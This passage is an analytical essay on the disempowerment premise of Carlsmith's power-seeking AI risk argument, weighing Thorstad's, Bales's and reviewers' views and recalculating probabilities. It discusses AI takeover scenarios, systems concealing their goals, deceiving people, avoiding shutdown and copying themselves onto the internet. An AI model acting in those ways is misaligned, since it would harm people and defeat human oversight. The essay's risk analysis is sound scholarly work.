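Thorstad's objection about ability applies only to the extent that an argument relies on "less radically powerful agents". Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion but still expects superintelligence by 2070 can assume that AI will have the superpowers Bostrom describes, without assuming that it will gain them as quickly as he suggests. This would answer the objection about ability, but they would still have to explain why people failed to react in time. Similarly, Bales and colleagues treat the singularity hypothesis as one of several reasons to expect extremely capable AI.

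Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also notes an earlier survey of top-cited AI researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, it would have twenty years to improve before Carlsmith's deadline. It is hard to say how far it would get in that time, and rejecting the singularity hypothesis doesn't settle the question.

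His reasons for rejecting the hypothesis are still relevant to the slower route. If each improvement in AI takes more research than the one before, progress beyond human level will be slower under any scenario. Thorstad points out that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that chips kept improving because companies spent vastly more on them. Such diminishing returns make superintelligence by 2070 less likely than a simple extrapolation of growth would suggest, but chips still improved rapidly for more than forty years. Thorstad doesn't estimate how capable AI would be in 2070 if growth were merely fast, and his criticism of the disempowerment premise would be much stronger if he did.

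Another crux is what to believe when an argument is missing. Thorstad's case against the singularity relies on the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. If permanent disempowerment is extraordinary, the lack of a detailed argument for it is enough to justify a low credence. That seems reasonable when judging the whole scenario from today's standpoint. It is less clear for Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns what would happen *after* misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. By then, the prior probability of disempowerment would presumably be much higher, and the lack of an argument might justify only uncertainty.

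Bales takes a middle position. He thinks people should be sceptical of apocalyptic claims that lack strong evidence, but he says he hasn't argued for this attitude. He concludes only that the matter is unsettled.

Defenders can also say that a small probability is enough. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post from Thorstad's blog, calls this kind of reply "the nontrivial probability gambit" and opens with a version of it in which even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Even if this reply justifies caution, it doesn't support Carlsmith's 40% estimate, because it defends only a probability of 1%.

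### What people would lose

How capable AI must be to disempower people depends on what counts as disempowerment. Bales distinguishes power *over* people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things, the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Carlsmith uses "power" in the second sense when he discusses power-seeking AI, for whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. One party can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthy and can do more too. AI systems could therefore become very powerful in Carlsmith's sense without leaving people worse off. The disempowerment premise needs an argument that AI would gain power at people's expense, as well as an argument that it would gain a great deal of power.

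Bales then describes three ways people could be worse off. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people, unlike a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales doesn't rank the three by how capable AI would have to be, but his analysis suggests that they differ in this respect.

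Domination may require the least intelligence, if the mere ability to control people counts as domination. Numerous, capable AI systems in charge of important military and economic systems would plausibly have that ability, and much of it would come from the positions people had given them.

Bales sees two reasons why AI systems would want to actually control people: to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Weak systems couldn't do it, and extremely strong ones might not bother, because they would do the work better themselves and have little to fear. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". AI might pass through this zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist, because any system able to overpower people may already have no use for them. Even inside the zone, a system might do better by trading with people than by using force, which invites retaliation. So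 greater capability does not always make AI more dangerous in this way.

Incapacitation does not require a Goldilocks zone. A system that seeks as many resources as possible has a reason to take what people need to live, even if those people are neither useful nor threatening to it. Bales thinks this is plausible mainly if AI systems have goals that span very long periods and very large scales, and for which more is always better. Incapacitation also requires the ability to take nearly everything despite human resistance. Of the three losses, it probably requires the greatest superiority over human opposition, and Thorstad's nuclear comparison fits it best.

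Disenfranchisement covers a wide range of cases. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and decide what happens there. This would take extraordinary technology, but AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity. If people had weapons that were destructive enough, AI systems might leave Earth alone out of self-interest. He also mentions a society in which humans and AI live together and AI has most of the control. AI systems could gain that control through their numbers and the positions they hold, with only a modest lead in ability.

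A defender of Carlsmith could use these distinctions to choose a kind of disempowerment that less capable AI could bring about. But this would make the Catastrophe premise, to which Carlsmith gives 95%, harder to defend. People who flourish on Earth while AI runs the galaxy have lost something, but whether that loss is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lay in space and on whether the AI civilisation is a good one. Thorstad (2026) cites Bales as arguing that many of these forms of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Bales's examples suggest this, although he mostly sets aside how bad each form would be.

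Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. If AI is radically more capable than humans, has very broad goals and pursues power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose, he finds the case for disempowerment relatively strong. Without those assumptions the case is notably weaker, and he considers the existing arguments for them speculative. This gives the evidential charge independent support. But empowerment is not the same as intelligence. Bales says three claims matter for whether AI gains power. The one about ability requires only that some systems be "substantially more capable than humans at a range of relevant tasks". The other two are that AI systems will outnumber people and that people will hand them a lot of power. AI systems might therefore gain extreme power by being moderately more capable than humans,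 numerous and entrusted with power by people.

### Ability and motive in the 2026 paper

In his later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad puts the doubt about ability under the Possibility premise and cites his singularity paper in support. In the singularity paper he argues against explosive growth, which supports this doubt only if slower growth could not produce powerful enough systems. Anyone who adds that assumption comes close to the logical version of the charge. But Thorstad gives this objection one sentence, in a list of objections he says he won't pursue, so that sentence is weak evidence that he accepts the logical version.

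Leonard Dung, another philosopher, first claims in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. He bases this claim on how fast AI is advancing and how capable it already is. Dung makes explicit an assumption about ability that Carlsmith's premises leave implicit. The difficulty Thorstad raised remains, because a trend in capability shows what AI may be able to do by some date, but not how much ability it would need to disempower humanity.

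The 2026 paper is mostly about motive. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that power is useful for almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably seek it. Thorstad separates these two claims, as he had done on his blog. For example, more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He then describes a much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks Carlsmith's argument needs this claim and that nobody has established it.

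One common argument for the disempowerment premise starts from misalignment. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal in training that makes it behave badly in other settings. Thorstad accepts that both happen, but says they don't show misalignment severe enough to support the premise. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous enough, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it would accept disempowering humans to get it. The known examples are much milder. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

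He also argues that more capable systems understand instructions better. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is weak evidence, because it only shows how a model answers a hypothetical question, and a system with dangerous goals could give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that such a system would have reason to conceal its goals. But his argument is a problem for anyone who defends the disempowerment premise by assuming superintelligence, because greater intelligence may make AI less likely to crudely misunderstand what people want, even as it makes AI more able to disempower them. The usual reply is the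 orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could understand perfectly well what people want and still not pursue it.

A second line of argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the immediate reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there by acting optimally. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

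Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. Suppose the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those available from another. Across the ways of reassigning rewards among the states, the state with more options then has more power at least as often as the other does. Shutdown leads only to itself, so under most reassignments it is better to avoid it. They conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

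Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown isn't the same as trying to disempower humanity. Second, power in this model is the ability to achieve one's goals, which might include saving whales. Third, he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. If the network has enough states, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

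Thorstad's last objection is that the theorem concerns rearrangements of an agent's values, while the agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the 1 it assigns to some other state, it will avoid shutdown. But we learn little from this unless training could easily have produced the second set of values. Thorstad says he could not easily have become someone who prefers robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, no matter how many crimes are added to his options.

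These objections count most against the claim that AI will seek power at all, which Carlsmith's disempowerment premise already assumes. Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes that the earlier ones hold, whereas Thorstad says he treats all six as unconditional. In Carlsmith's version, doubts about motive should therefore mainly lower the credences in the alignment and power-seeking premises. They should also lower his 40% credence in the disempowerment premise to the extent that systems willing to cause a trillion dollars of damage might still not want to disempower everyone.

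No system has to want that, either. Bales notes that if enough AI systems were outside human control, each could take a small amount of resources and together they could leave people without what they need. He leaves this possibility aside because working out how so many systems would interact would take a separate paper.

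## How the estimate changes when the capability level is stated

How much of Carlsmith's estimate survives without superintelligence depends on how his 40% credence in the disempowerment premise divides between stronger and weaker systems. Take only the futures in which his first four premises hold. Let *s* be the share of those futures in which AI is vastly superhuman, *a* the chance of disempowerment in them, and *b* the chance of disempowerment in the rest. Then

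0.40 = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Carlsmith gives the 0.40 but no values for *s*, *a* or *b*, so any figures for them are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks that vastly superhuman systems would disempower humanity 80% of the time and weaker ones 5% of the time. To reach 40%, that person must also think that about 47% of these futures contain vastly superhuman AI.

Someone who expects no superintelligence by 2070 sets *s* to zero, so the fifth credence equals *b*. If Carlsmith's other five credences stay the same, they multiply to about 0.128, and the total risk is 0.128 × *b*. That is 5.1% if *b* is 40%, 2.6% if *b* is 20%, and 0.6% if *b* is 5%. Depending on *b*, ruling out superintelligence could therefore leave the estimate unchanged or remove nearly all of it.

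The dispute with Thorstad is about *b*, which he thinks nobody has adequately supported. He offers no figure of his own, and a lack of support doesn't show that *b* is low.

The formula can also be solved for *b*. If *a* is 80%, each value of *s* implies the value of *b* that Carlsmith must hold for his credence to be 40%.

| Share of futures with vastly superhuman AI (*s*) | Implied chance of disempowerment in the rest (*b*) | Total risk for someone who keeps this *b* but sets *s* to zero |
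|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 47% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

A reader must attribute a high *b* to Carlsmith if they believe he gave little weight to superintelligence, and a low *b* if they believe he was mostly picturing a second, far more powerful species.

Carlsmith says that conditioning on "sufficiently advanced systems" would raise his numbers. This might be only because the first premise would then be certain, which by itself raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. His statement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks *a* is higher than *b*.

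Carlsmith's exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, provides better evidence. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), the danger comes from systems that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, for instance by designing nanomachines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream. Carlsmith answered that nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely scary to him, especially when combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he said, stories of takeover by persuasion, economic productivity or seizing conventional weapons "get harder to tell". Weaker systems would be left with those routes, so he probably puts *b* below *a*. He added that dangers nobody can think of now might be the largest category.

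He also asked how Soares's pessimism would change if takeoff were slower, if a decisive advantage over the rest of the world were harder to get, or if there were a wider gap between general AI and AI that can design lethal nanotechnology. This question comes close to asking for *b*. According to a published summary of Soares's reply, he considered it "pretty open-and-shut" that a system that thinks well enough can get such an advantage. His reply supports a high *a* but doesn't give an estimate of *b*.

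### Keeping the bar in one place

The product of the six credences is meaningful only if every premise concerns the same systems. The APS definition has a low capability threshold, so the 65% for the Possibility premise includes futures in which only weak systems exist. A reader who pictures a second advanced species when considering the disempowerment premise may inadvertently give 40% as the chance that *strong* systems would defeat humanity. Multiplying the two numbers would then combine the probability of developing AI that may be weak with the danger posed by strong AI.

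Suppose there is a 65% chance that weak or strong systems are possible by 2070, and a 30% chance that strong ones are. That leaves 35% for futures with weak systems only. Let disempowerment have a 40% chance with strong systems and 5% with weak ones, and let Carlsmith's credences in the second, third and fourth premises, which multiply to 0.208, apply equally to both. With his 95% for the Catastrophe premise, the total is

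0.208 × 0.95 × (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.05) ≈ 0.027.

The risk is therefore about 2.7%, a little over half of the 5.1% that results from treating the 65% and the 40% as estimates about the same systems. Strong systems contribute 2.4 percentage points and weak ones 0.3. A person with these beliefs should have assigned the fifth premise a probability of 21%.

The estimate can use either a high or a low capability level, as long as every premise uses the same one. With a high level, the credence in Possibility is 30% and the credence in disempowerment is 40%, and the total omits only the small contribution from weak systems. With a low level, the two credences are 65% and 21%.

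Nothing in the report shows that Carlsmith made this mistake. He tells readers to remember the weaker systems when they assign probabilities, and his 40% could be a proper average. For example, if strong systems account for 30 of the 65 percentage points, an 80% chance of disempowerment with strong systems and a 5% chance with weak ones average to 39.6%. But he also invites readers to use a different milestone of AI progress if they prefer, and to substitute their own forecasts for his 65%. Anyone who does this has to revisit the fifth premise too. A reader who switches to a higher milestone and lowers the probability of the first premise to 30%, but leaves the fifth at 40%, may be understating the risk, because the 40% was an average that included weaker systems.

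Soares uses his own definition instead of Carlsmith's: roughly, AI that can reason at enough length and depth to reach what he calls the "Scary Stuff". He says this change may explain some of their apparent disagreement. If he applies his definition to every premise, his figures are consistent, but they describe only the risk from very capable AI and can't be used to predict what weaker systems would do.

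### What a trillion dollars of damage indicates

The 2.7% estimate is based on the assumption that the fourth premise, more than $1 trillion of damage from misaligned power-seeking, is equally likely with weak and strong systems. A defender of Carlsmith can reasonably reject this assumption, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the premise is that the systems might have limited capabilities and plan over limited periods, which would limit the harm they do. Futures that meet the fourth premise should therefore contain a larger share of strong systems than futures in general, and *s* is the share in the futures that meet it.

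Suppose 30% of the futures that satisfy the first three premises contain strong systems, and that the damage is three times as likely in them. By Bayes' rule, the share of strong systems among the futures that reach the fifth premise is

(0.30 × 3) / (0.30 × 3 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.56.

With *a* at 80% and *b* at 5%, this raises the chance of disempowerment from 27.5% to about 47%. So someone who thinks strong systems are fairly unlikely could still give the fifth premise a probability above 40%.

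However, a threefold difference doesn't fit Carlsmith's own 65% for the fourth premise. For the average over strong and weak systems to come out at 65%, the damage would need a probability of 122% in the futures with strong ones. The example works only if the fourth premise has a credence of about 53% or less. If Carlsmith's 65% stands, a starting share of 30% can rise to at most 0.30/0.65, or 46%, and only if strong systems are certain to do a trillion dollars of damage while weak ones do it half the time. Even that is almost enough, since *a* at 80% and *b* at 5% then give 39.6% again. (The result matches the earlier one because Carlsmith happens to give 65% to both the first premise and the fourth.)

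Selection also reduces the correction for the shifting bar. In that example, strong systems already make up 46% of the futures that satisfy the first premise. If strong systems then cause the damage 90% of the time and weak ones 44% of the time, the fourth premise's probability still averages 65%, but the total rises from 2.7% to 3.5%. No amount of selection can raise the total above 3.8%, because the person in the example gives even strong systems only a 40% chance of disempowering humanity.

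It is unclear how strongly Carlsmith's damage threshold implies highly capable AI systems. His comparisons include Chernobyl, at about $770 billion, and COVID-19, which one estimate put at $16 trillion for the United States alone. Neither the reactor nor the virus needed intelligence to cause this damage. Many moderately capable AI systems could also exceed the threshold together.

A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence about people as well as AI systems. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before damage on this scale, so the fourth premise implies that people didn't respond adequately to those warnings. If the damage happened because defences were poor, *b* should go up, because weaker systems would face the same poor defences. If it happened because the systems were very strong, *s* should go up and *b* can stay the same. The damage therefore helps answer Thorstad's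 objection only if it happened because defences were poor.

The selection effect lowers the estimate for a reader who rules out strong systems altogether. If strong systems always cause the damage and weak ones cause it half the time, ruling out strong systems lowers the credence in the fourth premise from 65% to 50%. With *b* at 20%, the total is 2.0% instead of 2.6%.

### Whether multiplying premises gives too low an answer

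A different objection is that the whole method underestimates risk. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes the error as listing many stages leading to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. Its main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and concluded that Trump's overall chance was at most 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. According to the page, a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, and Silver's more likely mistake was to keep the 50% figure for each of the last two stages even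 given that Trump had already passed the first four.

Yudkowsky considers the method doomed and identifies three problems with it. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other ways to reach the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product.

If AI systems could differ in capability, failing to update on earlier premises can make the estimate from Carlsmith's argument too low. Suppose half the futures that satisfy the first three premises contain strong systems, with a 90% chance of a trillion dollars of damage and, if that happens, a 70% chance of disempowerment. In the other half, with weak systems, the chances are 40% and 10%. Across all these futures, the average probability is 65% for the fourth premise and 40% for the fifth, as in the report. But most futures that satisfy the fourth premise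 contain strong systems, so the probability of the fifth should be about 52%, which makes the total 6.6%. Someone who forgets to update would report 5.1%. This is the same selection effect as before, so a defender can't count it both as evidence of strong systems and as a separate correction for multiplying the probabilities.

Carlsmith defines each credence as conditional on the earlier premises, which avoids the error in principle, though he acknowledges that people may find it hard to imagine the update fully. He accepts that his estimates are lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. Systems too weak to count as APS might also seek power, so even his low capability threshold excludes some of the risk. He still thinks the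 premises capture his main uncertainties and says he would feel much less worried if one turned out to be false.

Readers disagree about how serious this is. According to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which describes a model built on Carlsmith's premises, discussants thought his structure was biased towards optimism because humanity survives if any one premise fails. They didn't recommend replacing it with a structure in which survival requires many things to go right. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how such a structure can be biased towards pessimism. If ten routes to disempowerment each have a 5% chance and are treated as independent, the total is about 40%, the same as Carlsmith's fifth credence. If all ten depend on the same failure by governments to respond, the true figure could be much closer to 5%. The same error can affect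 attempts to support a high *b* by listing things weaker AI could do.

The three-premise check on Carlsmith's numbers, one of several reformulations in an appendix, runs as follows:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that would (35%).
- Deployed systems then disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

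Carlsmith lowered the second figure from 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy. Multiplying the probabilities gives 4.6%. If the number of stages had been lowering his estimate, halving it should have raised the estimate, but the estimate fell slightly. However, he doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

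He also rewrote both the short and the long version as reasons to expect that things will be fine. In the long rewrite, the fifth premise becomes a 60% chance that the power-seeking will not go on to disempower nearly everyone. The implied chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 95% with either wording. None of the versions separates strong systems from weak ones. The three-premise version makes this separation harder, because its 20% figure combines the damage, the disempowerment and the judgement that this is a catastrophe.

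The number of stages also can't explain the largest disagreement about the short version. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy, but said the gap between 5% and 77% was wide enough to show a substantive disagreement.

Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method of breaking an estimate into steps in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky criticised his use of it to estimate the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman said that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw no serious alternative path to success. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having watched several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he pointed out that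 people often forecast how many customers will complete a series of steps by estimating each step, and do much better than by guessing the final rate. Those forecasters can compare their estimates with what customers actually do, whereas nobody can check an estimate of the share of trillion-dollar AI disasters that end in human disempowerment.

There is little direct evidence on whether multiplying stages improves forecasts. The blogger niplav (2024) reviewed the question and found mostly studies of other techniques, such as splitting a sales trend into its components. According to an earlier review that niplav quotes, breaking a question down can make forecasts worse if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole. That could well apply to the disempowerment premise, because people have to judge a world that nobody has seen.

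niplav also ran a small test with GPT-4, on 100 forecasting questions that resolved after the end of its training data. The model scored −0.206 when told to multiply conditional probabilities and −0.439 when told to answer directly, on a scale where numbers closer to zero are better. niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result. The direct prompt allowed only a number, though, while the other had the model write out its reasoning. The extra reasoning may have helped more than the multiplication, and niplav suspects that it outweighed a real bias towards zero.

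Carlsmith gets a range of about 1% to 40% from low and high values for his premises, because changes to the premises compound when multiplied. Six premises at 46% each give about 1%, while six at 86% give about 40%. A reader who rules out superintelligence and sets *b* at 5% gets 0.6%, which is below this range. Carlsmith also sampled the premises from probability distributions, which narrowed the range somewhat, but he warned that this method misses some correlations. Capability is a likely source of these correlations, because more capable systems make both the damage and the disempowerment more probable.

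Uncertainty about the premises can also make the average misleading. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, put the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. When conditional probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude, he says, a few very dangerous possibilities can account for most of the average. Similarly, in the opening example, if *s* is 47%, just over half of the futures carry a 5% chance of disempowerment, although the average is 40%. The average is still the right number for someone who wants the overall probability and doesn't know which kind of future is coming, but not for someone who already has good reason to think that AI will not be vastly superhuman.

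## What reviewers and forecasters said about the disempowerment premise

Carlsmith gave the disempowerment premise a probability of 40%, and other people have estimated it too. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft report, and Carlsmith (2021) published them with some of his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added two more, for a total of twelve. Two reviewers are anonymous. The others are the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, three people who have worked on AI risk (Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called himself less steeped in the debate. The review form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for short answers and rough subjective probabilities.

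The third column of the table multiplies each person's credences in the fourth and fifth premises. The product is the chance that misaligned power-seeking leads to disempowerment if the first three premises hold.

| Reviewer | Fifth premise | Fourth and fifth together | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 90% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 9% | 2% |
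| Lifland | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

Eight of the twelve gave the fifth premise more than Carlsmith's 40%, and their median is 57%. Yet their median total is just under 3%, compared with his 5%, so most of the low totals come from doubts about other premises. Wallace, for example, thinks disempowerment is likely if the earlier premises hold, but gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be possible by 2070.

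The anonymous software engineer gives the fifth premise 90% and the fourth 10%. This person expects warning shots and feedback to prevent very damaging failures, so any remaining disaster would presumably be one that people couldn't control. Aschenbrenner also expects people to correct dangerous AI, but his optimism mostly lowers his credence in the fifth premise. Two people with similar views about correction can therefore give very different credences to the fifth premise. They are much closer in the third column, at 9% and 13%.

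A high total probability requires a high credence in the fifth premise, because a product can't exceed any of its factors. Kokotajlo, for example, couldn't have reached 65% with a low credence in that premise. A low total, however, is compatible with any credence in it. Carlsmith remarked in an online discussion of the draft that almost any story of AI takeover implies the last three premises, so counting routes to takeover outside the argument wouldn't do much to raise a total held down by the fifth.

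Thorstad's published papers give no figure for the fifth premise, disempowerment, but his review gave 0.5%. Carlsmith's summary of the review says that Thorstad was sceptical about permanent disempowerment and wanted a more positive argument that AI would seek power. The doubt about power-seeking affects Thorstad's total more. If he raised his credence in the fifth premise to 40%, his total would still be below 0.002%, because he gives the alignment premise 0.1%. With Carlsmith's figures for both premises, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%.

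Carlsmith's summaries of the reviewers' main objections contain little about how capable AI would have to be. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to advantages humans might have that don't come from intelligence. Kokotajlo, whose median date for advanced AI was 2030, thought useful warning shots could fail to occur in many ways. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft similarly thought it implausible that people would notice the deception, hold back unsafe systems and limit the damage if all of this happened by 2035. This argument concerns the time available to prepare, and it applies to moderately capable systems as well as superintelligent ones. Only Aschenbrenner's and Soares's exchanges with Carlsmith bear closely on the capability level.

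### Aschenbrenner and the gap Carlsmith has in mind

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) compared a misaligned AI system to China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He said that competition keeps such agents in check, and that society also manages to control Amazon. He argued that a dangerous AI system would face rival AI systems, narrow AI built for cyber defence, and governments that could intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centres. He thought catastrophe required either "foom", in which one system suddenly leaps far ahead of everyone else, or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years.

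Carlsmith denied that his argument needed foom, and in his reply he described the capability gap more plainly than he had in the report. He was mainly concerned that, unless people find a competitive way to align AI, misaligned systems will usually be "much smarter and more capable" than humans, even if humans cooperate as well as they realistically can and use whatever tools they control. He thought the gap would be wide enough for those systems to gain and keep power even while competing with one another. He imagined very powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website and hold each other in check, while humans can't compete with any of them.

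This reply is strong evidence that Carlsmith was picturing a large advantage in ability when he defended the premise, but it doesn't show that the premise needs superintelligence. The systems only have to beat the cooperation and tools that people would have, so a modest lead might be enough if cooperation is poor and the tools are weak. The reply confirms that the gap in ability matters, but Carlsmith doesn't say how large a gap he means by "much smarter".

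Carlsmith then describes two ways for people to stay competitive. They could build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Failing that, they could rely on narrower AI tools, control of computing power, existing military strength and whatever useful work they could get from misaligned systems. Carlsmith considers this second approach a temporary fix, if it works at all, and guesses that his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much it would achieve. He assumes, though, that the leading systems will keep getting more capable, so the fix might last if progress stalled a little above human level.

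Some of Carlsmith's other replies assume less capable AI. He argued that because training takes most of the computing power, a system that has already been trained could be a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips, and could buy more or persuade people to provide them. Aschenbrenner thought it would be easy to tell one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith answered that if the defending system were also misaligned, people would have to control it too, and wanting it to win would give them a reason to grant it more autonomy and resources. He also said that many systems could be misaligned at once without conspiring, because nobody had worked out how to align them.

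He did not share Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a complete takeover. A system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might become one more problem that the world lives with. That outcome is plausible for systems of moderate ability, but it would fall far short of permanent disempowerment.

### Soares and the narrow band

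Soares expects very capable AI, so his review indicates how that expectation affects the probability given to the fifth premise. He quickly chose probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six premises. Their product is about 69%, which he thought was too low.

One of his two reasons for the 95% on disempowerment concerns capability. He believes few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. In his view, small improvements in the quality of thinking can greatly increase what a system can do. He says he could accomplish a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't accomplish with a million hours by six-year-olds. Likewise, a nanomachine design that is 90% finished doesn't have 90% of the effect of a finished one. He thinks AI could go very quickly, conceivably over a weekend, from being too weak to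 cause a major disaster to being strong enough to end humanity.

Carlsmith doubted the general claim about jumps. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of improvement, even though flying differs sharply from not flying. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He was also sympathetic to the idea of a narrow band, and said he had been considering revising his fifth credence to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. That revision would have raised the credence from 40%, and may partly explain why his total rose in 2022.

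Soares's other reason is that people would waste any warning they got. He described COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that the world would not even ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted that countries reacted strongly to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a bioweapon before people stopped it by turning off the whole internet. He could readily imagine that countries would then ban research and threaten to bomb any nation that built large enough computing clusters. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger summarized his reply: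 Soares agreed that such a disaster might be shocking enough, but predicted that it wouldn't happen because so few systems would fall in the necessary range of ability.

The two reasons can be combined in a formula. Let *q* be the share of trillion-dollar disasters in which the systems are already strong enough to disempower everyone at once, and *r* the chance that people fail to stop the problem after any other disaster. The fifth credence is then

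*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Soares's 95% would require *q* to be about 92% if *r* were 40%, but only 50% if *r* were 90%. Soares gives no value for either, so readers can't tell from his review how much of the 95% comes from expecting strong AI and how much from expecting people to respond badly. Carlsmith thought he and Soares differed on many things, including the ease of alignment, the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage and the competence of civilisation.

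Soares's view relies on extreme capability but not on an intelligence explosion. Bensinger reports that it doesn't depend heavily on AI speeding up its own development beforehand, though it doesn't rule this out. Soares cares less about whether the final period lasts three months or three years than about how well prepared people are when it begins.

### The superforecasters

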